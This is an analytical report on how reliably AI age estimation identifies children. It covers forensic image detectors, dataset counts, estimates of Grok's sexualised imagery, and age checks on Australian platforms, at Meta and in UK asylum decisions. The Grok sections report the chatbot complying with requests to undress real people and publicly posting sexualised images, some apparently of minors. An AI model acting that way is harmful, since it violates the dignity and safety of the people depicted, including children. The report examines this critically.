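The youngest children, who are the easiest to classify in portraits, were among the hardest to find on the farm. The register included four children aged six or under, and the system never estimated an age below seven for any of them. Adults often carried them, and their faces were turned away or pressed against the adult. Teenagers were a problem because their ages are hard to estimate even in laboratory tests on existing photographs, where the average error for ages 13 to 18 was more than 5.4 years.

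Human review did not solve these problems. The children's faces in the footage were only 22 to 38 pixels across, smaller than the faces in typical NIST border photographs, which have 38 pixels between the pupils alone. Reviewers couldn't tell neighbouring age bands apart in the crops, so they could neither confirm nor reject the software's estimate. Nowak concludes that each report should be treated as a lead and never as evidence of age.

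The trial also shows that a correct total can hide wrong identifications. The system had to recognise when several sightings were of the same child, and at first it reported up to nine times as many children as the register listed. One group of settings correctly counted 22 people on the register one day, but it did so by merging sightings of different people. Of the 91 merges that Nowak could check, 69 were wrong.

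### Blurred pictures and covered eyes

Police searching for abuse material most want to avoid overlooking children, so forensic researchers usually fix the missed-child rate at a low level and then measure the false alarms. Gaul and colleagues set their detector to miss 1% of minors on a test set of about 39,000 faces. They then ran it on 20,000 harder faces, with strongly turned heads, extreme expressions, blur or bad lighting. It still missed about 1% of minors, but the share of flagged faces that belonged to minors fell from 56% to 51%.

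The detector did much worse than this average on some kinds of picture. It missed about 3% of minors in blurry or low-contrast pictures and 7% in those with faded colours. It also missed about 6% of minors whom a classifier had labelled Black or Asian, but almost none of those labelled white. Gaul and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the group results, because many of the Black and Asian faces came from collections with poor image quality.

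The results for turned heads show how the proportion of children in a set of pictures can distort a comparison. In pictures of faces turned far to the side, 92% of flags were correct, compared with 31% in blurry pictures. But most of the extreme poses came from a database of children's faces, so almost any flag would have been correct. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that age is easier to judge from a profile than from a frontal portrait.

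On the easier test set, Gaul and colleagues also had to raise an ordinary age estimator's cut-off from 18 to 32 to miss only 1% of minors. The best algorithms in NIST's August 2025 results needed a cut-off of only 26, even though NIST's figure covers seventeen-year-olds alone. Part of the difference is due to the software, but an operator who applies a cut-off from portrait tests to ordinary photographs is likely to miss more children than expected.

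Some forensic images have a black bar over the eyes to conceal the victim's identity. In *Improving Age Estimation in Minors and Young Adults with Occluded Faces* (2020), Chaves, Fidalgo and colleagues measured how such bars affect age estimates by adding them to ordinary photographs of people aged up to 25. An estimator trained only on uncovered faces had an MAE of 3.58 years on uncovered faces and 6.46 on covered ones. Training on both kinds reduced the error on covered faces to 4.19 years but raised it slightly on uncovered faces, to 3.95. Gaul and colleagues' newer network, which had no special training for covered faces, did about as well on the same kind of test, with an MAE of 4.11 years across covered and uncovered faces, compared with 4.07 for the best model by Chaves and colleagues.

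### How police analysts judge age

In British police forces, specialist analysts decide whether an image shows a child. German analysts must also distinguish children under 14 from those aged 14 to 17. Age-estimation software is meant to speed up this work and reduce the number of distressing images people have to view. The analysts' reliability therefore affects both the decisions they make and the value of having a person check the software.

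The little evidence available is not very reassuring. Faghel-Soubeyrand, Kloess and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Features for Human Categorisation of Adult and Child Faces*, summarise an earlier study in which agreement between experienced officers classifying such images was "not always adequate". The officers found it particularly hard when a person's face and body suggested different levels of maturity. In a follow-up, analysts said they looked for large eyes, a small nose, a round face, smooth skin, developing teeth and the absence of visible cheekbones.

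To find out which features people really use, Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues showed 16 volunteers, nine of them police analysts, thousands of partial images of 12 ordinary faces. Each image revealed a random selection of the face's visual detail, and the volunteers answered "child" or "adult". The eyes, nose and jawline helped them recognise children, which partly matches what the analysts had said. The area around the eyebrows and the bridge of the nose helped them recognise adults. The program adjusted the amount of detail so that everyone was right about 75% of the time, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurate analysts are. Twelve faces are also too few to show how people judge someone close to 18.

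In *Improving Borderline Adulthood Facial Age Estimation through Ensemble Learning*, Anda, Lillis and colleagues (2019) combined several estimators and reached 68% accuracy for ages 16 and 17, four times that of DEX. They still did not expect software to replace trained investigators, partly because courts need expert testimony. They also cite a study that found people, regardless of occupation, to be poor at estimating the ages of young faces.

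If both the software and the analyst are unreliable near age 18, having one check the other helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A 16-year-old who looks 21, for example, may mislead both.

### Drawings and generated people

Age estimators trained on photographs do worse on drawings. Kireev and colleagues cite a study in which estimators trained on human faces performed poorly on 980 faces from children's book illustrations. In their own test, Rekognition missed some drawn children because it didn't detect a face. They don't report a separate catch rate for drawings, so it could be far below the overall 64.1%.

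The opposite mistake, taking a cartoon adult for a child, also seems likely. A model trained on photographs may learn that large eyes, a small nose and a round face are signs of childhood, but many cartoonists draw adults this way too.

A drawn character has only an apparent age, so whether an age estimate is wrong depends on whose judgement it is supposed to match. The artist may have intended an age, or a story may state one, but neither settles how old the character looks. Kireev and colleagues' annotators ignored captions, so their test counts a detector as wrong about a cartoon when it disagrees with the annotators. The same answer could be counted as correct with a different pair of annotators.

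Realistic generated people raise the same difficulty, even if the software finds their faces easily. Two of the public datasets of children's faces that Kireev and colleagues list contain only AI-generated images. A detector's score on such a dataset can show only how well its estimates match the ages assigned to the images or people's judgments of how old the faces look. Even for a real person, the birth date can be the wrong standard for judging an estimate. If a generator shows a forty-year-old woman as she might have looked at ten, an estimate of 40 is wrong for the picture.

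An age estimate can help where the definition of CSAM includes apparent age, but the legality of these images often depends on other facts. According to Creţu and colleagues, laws around the world also prohibit photographic AI-generated abuse images that reproduce the likeness of a real child, and an age estimator can't identify the child. Countries differ in how they treat drawings and cartoons, so an age estimate for the same drawing could matter to a prosecutor in one country but not in another. Legal terms and penalties also vary, and the status of some AI-generated material is still disputed.

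## Studies that count children with a classifier

The tests described so far scored the software on labelled pictures. A researcher who counts children in a large collection runs the software on unlabelled pictures and publishes the number it flags, so readers have to rely on a separate check of its errors. In several well-known counts, that check measures something different from what the published number seems to measure.

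### A flagged share below the false-alarm rate

In *Neglected Risks*, Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) wanted a way to remove children's images from AI training datasets. Their main example was #PraCegoVer, a collection of Instagram posts with Portuguese captions. After they discarded near-duplicates and posts whose text did not match the picture, 272,245 images remained. They used a version of LLaVA to check whether each image contained a child, and it flagged 41,900 (15.39%).

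Caetano and colleagues told the model to ignore cartoons, drawings and children whose faces were not visible, because they thought such pictures posed little risk to privacy. The boy running away at the sports day would not count. The 15.39% is therefore the share of images that the model flagged as showing a real, identifiable child.

To choose the model, the researchers tried 24 configurations with each of three questions on 1,364 images they had labelled by hand, 701 with identifiable children and 663 without. They picked the combination with the highest catch rate, 99.0%, and accepted its false-alarm rate of 24.4%. On 100,000 photographs from Open Images, a large labelled collection of Flickr pictures, it had a catch rate of 71.7% and a false-alarm rate of 16.2%.

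Neither pair of rates can be right for the Instagram collection. At a false-alarm rate of 24.4%, the model would have flagged about 66,400 images even if none of them showed a child. The correction formula for prevalence gives impossible answers with both pairs:

(0.1539 − 0.244) / (0.990 − 0.244) = −12.1%

(0.1539 − 0.162) / (0.717 − 0.162) = −1.5%

Chance doesn't explain this, because the margins of error are too small to bring either test's false-alarm rate down to 15.39%. The 95% margin is about 3.3 percentage points for the 663 Instagram images and 0.3 for the 50,000 child-free Open Images pictures. The model must have raised false alarms less often on the full collection than in either test.

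The most likely reason is the choice of test images. Caetano and colleagues drew the Instagram test images from posts that mentioned things such as family, school or the beach, and they chose some of the child-free ones, such as a crowd or a woman holding two dolls, specifically to confuse the models. Such images help reveal a model's weaknesses, but most Instagram posts are presumably easier to classify. In Open Images, every child-free picture had a man or a woman in it, whereas an Instagram collection also contains plates of food and posters.

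Faulty labels probably raised the false-alarm rate on Open Images further. Caetano and colleagues checked the model's errors and found children labelled "man" or "woman", as well as pictures of children with no child label at all. If one in ten of the pictures labelled child-free showed a child, and the model flagged 71.7% of those, its real false-alarm rate would be about 10%. Many people labelled "girl" were also adult women, so some of the model's apparent misses were correct.

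Nobody measured the false-alarm rate on the Instagram collection as a whole, and the estimated prevalence depends heavily on it:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Prevalence if the catch rate is 99.0% | Prevalence if the catch rate is 71.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.5% | 21.5% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| 15% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The true share of images with an identifiable child could therefore be almost zero or about a fifth. Caetano and colleagues are careful to describe the 41,900 images as flagged, but a reader could easily conclude that 15% of the collection shows children.

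The result is more useful for removing images, which was the aim of Caetano and colleagues. A developer who deletes everything the model flags loses 15.39% of the collection, however many of the flags are false alarms, and may find that loss acceptable. But if 10% of the images show an identifiable child, a model that catches 99.0% of them would leave about 270 in the collection, and one that catches 71.7% would leave about 7,700. Many of those would show teenagers, whom the model often classified as adults. Caetano and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee complete removal.

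The researchers tested another configuration that would have been better for counting. It caught 96.9% of the child images with a false-alarm rate of 12.4%. It missed 22 child images, compared with seven for the configuration they chose, but raised half as many false alarms. Choosing the highest catch rate makes sense for removal, but it also makes the reported 99.0% slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of 72 results on the same images they used to report it.

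One model's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked only whether the picture contained any children, a LLaVA version built on the Mistral language model detected 87.0% of the child images and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the others. With the added instructions about cartoons and hidden faces, it detected 14.7% and wrongly flagged 62.1%. A study that names its model but not its prompt therefore omits information that can reverse the results.

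Caetano and colleagues also tried a conventional age estimator, which used less than a seventeenth of the energy and caught 85.8% of the child images. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the catch rate and the share of child-free images correctly left unflagged) was 77.3%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 31%. They judged it too unreliable for removal, and it would also have been poor for counting children.

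### Grok and people who look "18 or younger"

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in swimwear, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days. There were too many to look at individually, so organisations estimated how many showed children by taking samples and using software.

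AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, published the first of these counts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to label the apparent age, gender and clothing of anyone shown. The model labelled 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger.

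This group includes people who look 18, so it is a year wider than "minors". Bouchaud states the age limit correctly, but the title of the project page, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), could lead readers to treat the two as the same. The extra year could matter a lot because the people in the images tended to look young. The women had a median apparent age of 22.5, and 92% of them looked under 30. Bouchaud doesn't say how many of the 400 images showed someone who looked exactly 18.

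The medians are half-years, 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men, so Gemini may have given age ranges, such as 20 to 25, which Bouchaud then converted to midpoints. If so, the 2% also depends on that conversion, as did the label for the sixteen-year-old at the sports day.

A modest error rate could account for the whole figure. About 13,900 of the 20,000 images showed women. If Gemini wrongly classed the women in 3% of those images as 18 or younger, that error would produce more than 400 flags. Ren and colleagues found that a newer Gemini model classed only 1.4% of adults as minors, but the adults in their study were not concentrated just above the cut-off. The opposite error is also likely, since the same model missed 19.2% of minors.

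Bouchaud checked 100 random images by hand and confirmed the shares for clothing and gender. The sample was little help in checking ages, because it would contain only about two images from the 18-or-younger group. Bouchaud then went through the images that Gemini had placed in that group by hand and found 30 of "young, sometimes very young, women/girls in minimal attire". A few of the generated images showed children who looked under five.

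The second check supports the most urgent claim, that Grok produced such images of children, but it doesn't establish how common they were. The phrase "women/girls" doesn't specify how many of the 30 looked like adults, and nobody searched the other 19,600 images for children Gemini had missed. The images also came in clusters, with several of the worst examples traced to replies under a single post. Bouchaud does not extrapolate from the collected images to the rest of X.

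According to its report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics later passed images of people "suspected of being minors" to French regulators and to an organisation that reports illegal content. This use of suspected cases requires no estimate of prevalence. Each image was a lead for someone else to investigate, as Nowak's sightings at the farm were.

### From 101 images to 23,000

The most widely quoted estimate, 23,338 sexualised images of children, came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH got its estimate by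 scaling up the 101 images, since each sampled image represents about 231 on X.

The random sample is a strength because it makes it possible to calculate the sampling error. A count of 101 has a standard error of about 10 and a 95% interval of about 82 to 123. Multiplying that interval by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. CCDH also expressed its estimate as one such image every 41 seconds, for which the same interval gives a range of 34 to 50 seconds.

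This interval covers only sampling error and assumes that CCDH labelled all 20,000 images correctly. Labelling error could easily be larger than sampling error. CCDH labelled nearly 12,900 of the sexualised images in the sample as showing only adults, many of whom were probably young women. If CCDH had mistaken the people in just 0.5% of such images for children, about 64 of the 101 would be wrong. The 1.4% false-alarm rate that Ren and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Flash would produce about 180 false alarms, more than the whole count.

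Software alone therefore couldn't have produced a reliable figure, and the quality of the human review matters more than the sample size. The Decoder's table describes the counts as based on "AI-assisted analysis", while a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* calls the sample "manually reviewed". If people reviewed only the images the software flagged as showing children, they could remove false alarms but not find children it had missed, so the count would tend to be too low. If they reviewed all 20,000 images, the remaining error would be their own and would likely be greatest for people who look 16 to 20.

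The definition of "sexualised" also affects what the 23,000 figure means. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH included photorealistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as sexual positions, and that it did not look at the users' prompts. The figure therefore mixes altered photographs of real children with images of people who never existed. It is also a count of images, not children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the web, gives the same warning about its own data in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, because some creators make large sets of pictures of one child.

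The two groups' results for Grok differ by more than chance would explain. Bouchaud found 30 images in a collection of 20,000, and CCDH found 101 in a sample of the same size. CCDH's period extended a week later, into the height of the trend, and its definition covered more than minimal clothing. Bouchaud's collection was also not a random sample. It is unknown how much each difference contributed or how far the two sets of reviewers would have agreed about the same faces. Conger and colleagues avoided the problem in their analysis of 525,000 Grok images by estimating only the number of sexualised images of women.

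The figure was later repeated without its uncertainty. In a letter to the technology secretary, reproduced by TheyWorkForYou (2026), British MPs wrote that the research "found 23,000 generated images that appeared to depict children". CCDH found 101 and estimated the rest. It would be more careful to say that Grok probably posted tens of thousands of sexualised images of people who looked like children, provided that the reviewers seldom mistook young adults for minors. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) also reports that 29 of the 101 images were still public on 15 January, a finding that needs no extrapolation.

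### Family accounts on TikTok

Human labelling can avoid some of these problems, especially if the labellers have more to go on than a face. Schirmer, Voggenreiter and Pfeffer (*More Skin, More Likes!*, 2024) studied TikTok accounts that adults run but that feature children under 13, the platform's minimum age for an account. They collected 5,896 videos from 115 accounts. They judged toddlers' ages by eye and, in less clear cases, looked for an age in the video or profile. They dropped two accounts where the age was still unclear.

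Two people then labelled every video and found that 19.57% showed a child in revealing clothing, which included swimwear and anything that exposed the belly. Their kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.67 for this label and only 0.41 for whether a child wore make-up, partly because TikTok's filters can imitate make-up. Schirmer and colleagues report no kappa for whether a child was under 13, although twelve- and thirteen-year-olds are as hard to tell apart as people on either side of 18.

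Their selection of accounts limits the result more than their labelling does. They searched for words such as "child" and "kid" and for phrases that TikTok suggested, including "child model", so the study can't show how common children are on TikTok. The 19.57% share of videos with revealing clothing also depends on the mix of accounts they found. The share was 14% for family accounts, 26% for fashion and 46% for sports, where gymnasts' clothing counts as revealing. If each type had supplied a third of the videos, the overall share would have been 29%. The comparison between videos within the study is more reliable. Those with revealing clothing attracted more likes and more comments on the child's appearance.

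### Making a count checkable

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) estimated how often Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. It is the best-documented count of Grok's images and, although it doesn't concern children, its design would suit a study that did. The researchers ran an open vision-language model on 50,041 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had generated an image. The model flagged 2,643. One of the researchers then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526 (58%), so the model's count alone would have been 73% too high.

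They also had three people independently label 200 conversations, half of them flagged and half not, and published the labelers' agreement (a kappa of about 0.73) and the reasons for their disagreements. They estimated the prevalence at 2.94% to 3.05%. The lower figure excludes 57 conversations in which users said they were the person in the picture and may have consented.

Even this range is too narrow, because it leaves out missed cases. The model's published catch rates, 98.5% for requests and 98.3% for Grok's compliance, appear to reflect one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations in the test. The full collection had about 47,400 unflagged conversations. If 1% of those were also missed cases, the model missed about 470, and the true prevalence is about 4%. But one missed case in 100 is compatible with anything from a dozen to more than 2,500 in the full collection. A catch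 rate measured on a sample split evenly between flagged and unflagged conversations can be very misleading when most of the collection is unflagged.

A study that counts children should therefore draw a random sample of the flagged images and another of the unflagged ones from the collection it describes, and have people label both. The prevalence is then

(flagged share × share of flagged images with a child) + (unflagged share × share of unflagged images with a child)

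Suppose Caetano and colleagues had labelled 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images, and found children in 600 of the flagged images and 10 of the unflagged ones. The prevalence would be 0.154 × 0.60 + 0.846 × 0.01, or about 10.1%, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. Labelling 2,000 random images from the whole collection would give a margin of about 1.3 points. Sampling the flagged and unflagged images separately can't produce a negative estimate and doesn't rely on error rates measured on other pictures. It also shows that the model caught about 92% of the child images. However, it requires people to look at the pictures, including those of children who never agreed to it.

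The labels also need to include age. The missed-child rate depends heavily on the minors' ages, so the study should report it separately for at least young children, younger teenagers, and those aged 16 and 17. It should also report the false-alarm rate for adults in their late teens and early twenties separately from the rate for older adults. None of the Grok counts does this. The study should also break the errors down by sex and by skin tone or ancestry, which Caetano and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do because their datasets lacked the information. A small random sample won't be enough for these breakdowns, since 2,000 images contain only about 40 with children if the prevalence is 2%. The researcher would have to label extra images from each group and weight the results accordingly.

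Where captions or profiles state an age, labellers should use them to check the software, even if the software is given only the picture. Caetano and colleagues did this for their Instagram test set. They counted an older-looking teenager as a child if, for example, the picture came from a school's advertisement and the pupils wore uniforms. If they had labelled by appearance alone, they would have marked the software correct when it classified such a teenager as an adult.

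Finally, labellers must be able to answer "uncertain", and the study should publish how often they did. Kireev and colleagues left out the 63 pictures on which their annotators could not agree, and Schirmer and colleagues left out two accounts. Both studies dropped few cases, but dropping them makes a test easier and hides how many people fall near the age limit. If CCDH's reviewers had been sure that 70 of the 101 images showed children and unsure about the other 31, the estimate would have been about 16,000 images of apparent children and another 7,000 of people who might have been adults, before allowing for sampling error.

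## What deployments show: online age checks and asylum age decisions

Laboratory tests cover only the software's estimate, but in use someone must also decide whom to check, take the picture, act on the estimate and deal with people who say it is wrong. European Commission guidelines on protecting minors online recognise part of this difference. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* explains that they treat a method's accuracy separately from its reliability, meaning whether it works consistently in real conditions. Field evidence so far is much better on who gets checked and what happens afterwards than on how often the estimates are wrong.

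### Australia's missing checks

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. According to the regulator's March report, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March. eSafety warns against reading these totals as evidence of compliance. They count accounts, including unused ones, and one child may have had several. They also don't measure how many under-16s the platforms missed.

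Surveys give more information about the children who still had accounts. In an eSafety survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, the share whose child had an account fell from 49.7% before the law took effect to 31.3% afterwards. A larger eSafety study, which follows more than 4,000 children and families, found a smaller fall, from 52.4% to 42.1%. One possible reason for the difference is that parents don't know about every account.

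Among parents whose child still had an account, 66.8% said that the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. Most of these accounts therefore aren't evidence of how accurate the software is, because the child had not been checked. *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July, testers who had helped design the country's age-check regime opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. The Age Verification Providers Association says that age assurance "has barely been tried", as Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring big social in line* reports. The association's members sell age checks, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but eSafety's figures support it.

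Some platforms encouraged children who had already declared an age under 16 to take an age check, which made ordinary estimation errors much more damaging. If a fourteen-year-old has told the truth, the check can only leave her recorded age unchanged or replace it with a wrong one. eSafety said that platforms offering facial age estimation to these children would have known that many were likely to get "a false 16+ outcome", according to Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety*.

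Some platforms also let children repeat the check until they got a result of 16 or over. Under the normal model with an MAE of 2.5 years, someone aged 14 and a half has about a 31% chance of passing a cut-off of 16 on a single attempt. Five attempts would raise the chance of passing at least once to about 85% if the errors were independent. Reducing the MAE to 2 years would lower the single-attempt chance only to about 27%. Limiting retries could therefore help more than buying better software, even if the true figure for five attempts is below 85%.

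More accurate age estimates would not stop people from evading the checks, for example by presenting someone else's face or appearing to connect from another country.

In August, eSafety's commissioner said that enforcement action against platforms was likely, according to MLex (2026).

### What Meta's accuracy standard measures

Meta introduced AI age checks without publishing error rates, a demographic breakdown or its accuracy near the ages of 13, 16 and 18, as eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* points out. Meta now faces limits under a settlement with state attorneys general, which a federal judge in California signed on 26 August 2026 and which took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

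The digital-rights group EFF (2026) reproduces the relevant clauses. They limit the "U18 False Positive Rate", which is the missed-child rate.

| Type of method | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial products licensed by Meta | 3% | 10% | August 2027 |
| Meta's own methods, first limit | 7% | 14% | August 2027 |
| Meta's own methods, second limit | 5% | 10% | August 2028 |

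EFF's summary gives the limits as 3% and 10% for both types of method, but the clauses allow Meta's own methods to miss 5% of the younger group even after two years.

The standard isn't specific to faces, so meeting its limits would not show that facial age estimation works. Meta already uses AI to find likely teenagers, and in July it corrected its announcement, *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences*, to say that the AI does not use biometric data. The settlement also allows Meta to guess ages from how people use the service, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem*.

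But a face estimator could meet them if its cut-off were high enough. Under the normal model with an MAE of 2.5 years, a cut-off of about 21 would miss around 10% of people aged 16 and 17 and 2% of those aged 13 to 15. It would also class about 63% of people who have just turned 20, and 37% of those who have just turned 22, as minors. As EFF notes, the settlement sets no limit on how often adults are classed as minors. Meta has a commercial reason to avoid putting adults in teenage accounts, which have a two-hour daily limit and block most features between midnight and 6 a.m.

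The limits are also averages over each age band. In the same example, the software would miss about 7% of sixteen-year-olds and 13% of seventeen-year-olds, so a test with more sixteen-year-olds would give a lower miss rate. A rate of 10% could also be the average of 5% for boys and 15% for girls.

Another gap is that the settlement's limits appear to apply to each method separately. Suppose Meta offers two methods that each wrongly pass 10% of people aged 16 and 17, and a user who fails one may try the other. If the errors are independent, 19% of these minors will pass at least one. The settlement requires Meta to restrict the number of attempts, but a limit on the error rate of the whole process would better reflect how many minors get through.

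Finally, the count leaves out "method circumvention". Leaving it out makes sense when testing the estimator, but someone has to decide whether a minor passed because of an error or a trick. IAPP's *A view from DC* contrasts the settlement with New York's rules, which count inconclusive results as false positives and separately require platforms to detect circumvention with 98% accuracy. A Utah law, temporarily blocked by a court, would require 95% overall accuracy. If that means the share of all users classified correctly, a platform where 5% of users are minors could comply by classifying everyone as an adult. Meta's separate limits for younger and older teenagers are much better than a single requirement of this kind.

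A commentator in PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* calls the age-check section "reasonably good because it has measurement". That seems fair, but the first accuracy deadline is months away.

### Contesting an online result

In Britain, sites with pornography must use "highly effective" age checks, and the regulator's guidance accepts facial age estimation as one option. Robin Tombs, the head of Yoti, said in 2025 that most adults chose the face check over the company's other options, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*. If the face check places someone below the threshold, they can use Yoti's digital identity app or an official document instead. An adult who looks young therefore has to hand over more information than one who looks 40.

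Falling back on identity documents also carries risks. Citizen Digital reports that a breach at an outside age-verification company may have exposed the identity documents of 70,000 users of the chat service Discord. People without a suitable document may have no other way to prove their age.

The Meta settlement requires a "Clear and Conspicuous" way to appeal, a timely decision and a reason for it. The clause does not specify what evidence Meta may ask for, how quickly it must answer or whether a person must review the case. An adult could avoid the estimate, but Meta must treat new users as teenagers if it hasn't assessed their age within 14 days, though those who give an adult age get a separate set of protections.

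Users who pass an age check may have to take another, because Meta must monitor accounts for signs, including behaviour, that a user tricked the check, and then recheck that user. Meta must delete data collected solely for age checks after a "reasonable period", which the settlement does not define, but the deletion terms do not cover the resulting label. An adult wrongly classed as a teenager may therefore keep that label after Meta deletes the photograph.

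### The Home Office plan

The UK Home Office wants to use facial age estimation on asylum seekers who say they are children but have no documents to prove it, though it is not doing so yet. In July 2025 the responsible minister told Parliament that the software could be part of the system during 2026. The department now plans to test it throughout 2026 and use it at the border in 2027, according to its guide *Facial age estimation*, published on 29 May 2026. McKeon's *AI facial recognition to check age of asylum seekers* reports that the department has awarded a £322,000 contract to the IT company Akhter Computers. The algorithm comes from Cognitec.

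At present, immigration officers make an initial decision when they doubt a claimed age. They may treat the person as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that they are "significantly over 18". Otherwise officers refer the person to a local authority as a child, and social workers often carry out a fuller assessment. The software would give officers an age estimate during the initial decision. They would not use it if they already accepted that the person was a child, and they would still make the final decision.

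The government's case is partly that the software is faster and cheaper than X-rays or MRI scans, which the Home Office has stopped pursuing, and needs only a photograph. Its better argument is that officers also make serious mistakes. Jean, an asylum seeker from central Africa, told Context that officials had called him too tall to be 16, put his age at 26 and sent him to live with hundreds of adults. A Manchester charity says officials have told other children they were too tall or too hairy, according to The Jerusalem Post. An estimator that receives only an image of a face cannot take height or body hair into account, so it could in principle correct such mistakes.

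Mistakes in the other direction matter too. POST, Parliament's research office, notes that an adult wrongly placed with children could put them at risk.

Whether the software would help depends on how officers use it. Under one possible rule, officers could treat someone as an adult only if both they and the software put the person's age well over 18. The software could then prevent some wrong decisions without causing new ones, provided that officers remained as cautious as before. But if a high estimate persuades a doubtful officer, a child who would have received the benefit of the doubt could be treated as an adult. The guide says that officers can "test their judgement" against the estimate, but it does not say what they must do when the two disagree.

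It also doesn't set a cut-off, or "challenge age", and says only that the software could allow a margin of error similar to the one officers apply. Without a cut-off, nobody can calculate how many children the software would class as adults.

### What the tests say about asylum seekers

According to the guide, even the best systems are wrong by about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18, which leaves a lot of doubt about any one person. Suppose that half the people in dispute are 17 and a half and half are 22. Under the normal model, someone with an estimated age of 22 still has about a 26% chance of being 17 and a half.

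The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained an internal Home Office evaluation from April 2025. The department had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. On average, the best supplier's software estimated seventeen-year-olds to be over 18, and its errors were larger for people from sub-Saharan Africa, who formed the largest group in age disputes in 2025. Lighthouse Reports could not find out whether that supplier was Cognitec.

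Lighthouse Reports then analysed Cognitec's results in NIST's tests. With a cut-off of 18, the software classed more than two-thirds of sixteen-year-olds as adults on border photographs and more than a third on the better-lit application photographs. The border result is strong evidence against using 18 as the challenge age, but a poor guide to what would happen with a cut-off of 25. At that higher cut-off, Cognitec's earlier algorithm passed no more than 9% of seventeen-year-olds in any of the six groups tabulated above, though on good photographs. Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that demographic bias affects every algorithm in NIST's test and that its own bias is low compared with software of similar accuracy.

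Neither set of results comes from conditions close to those of a small-boat arrival. The Home Office's test included only about 500 people photographed at first encounter, and these pictures were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. The internal report says that ageing caused by trauma or the journey appeared to affect accuracy, but the test couldn't separate this effect from that of poor image quality. Taking a second, well-lit photograph of each person on arrival would help separate them. If the age estimate stayed too high in good light and fell after months of rest, image quality would be an unlikely explanation for the error.

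NIST's error rates are for seventeen-year-olds in general, but officers would use the software on those whose age they already doubt because of their appearance. These children are more likely to have mature faces, so the software will probably misjudge their age more often too.

The Home Office said the method had shown "promising performance and accuracy". Tim Cole, a professor at University College London's Institute of Child Health, called it "hideously inaccurate", according to The Independent's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed*. The practical question is whether officers who see an estimate make fewer mistakes than officers who don't. The guide reports no such comparison, and Lighthouse Reports describes none in the leaked evaluation. The Home Office has since commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its testing and trial reports independently.

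### Deference and the first decision

Maddie Harris of the Humans for Rights Network, a charity that works with refugees, calls the software a tool to legitimise decisions that officials have already made, The News International reports. The British Association of Social Workers expects "major safeguarding mistakes", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology at border*. In a report summarised by EIN, an immigration-law information service, a coalition of refugee and children's organisations warns of new risks to children unless the government adds robust safeguards.

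Deference to the estimate could weaken the existing safeguard of having two officers judge age. If each officer wrongly judges one child in five to be well over 18, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one child in 25. But if both follow the same estimate, the second officer adds no protection. Requiring each officer to record a judgement before seeing the estimate would preserve some of that independence, but the guide does not require this.

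*Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) argues that the timing of the decision is a problem even if accuracy improves. Officers decide before anyone considers the asylum claim and usually before the young person has spoken to a lawyer. A child classed as an adult goes into adult accommodation and the adult asylum procedure, may face detention, and loses protections such as having a responsible adult at the interview. The young person cannot appeal the initial decision and can only seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. Jha adds that calling the software "assistive" keeps it outside most rules for high-risk AI.

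The government can reply that all of this applies to the present system too. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld the policy behind these initial decisions and held that people should challenge individual errors rather than the policy itself. But only people who can find a lawyer in time can do that, and an official-looking estimate could make an error harder to contest. To challenge one, the child would need to know the estimate, the challenge age and the software's error rate for comparable people.

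### Why the true error rate stays hidden

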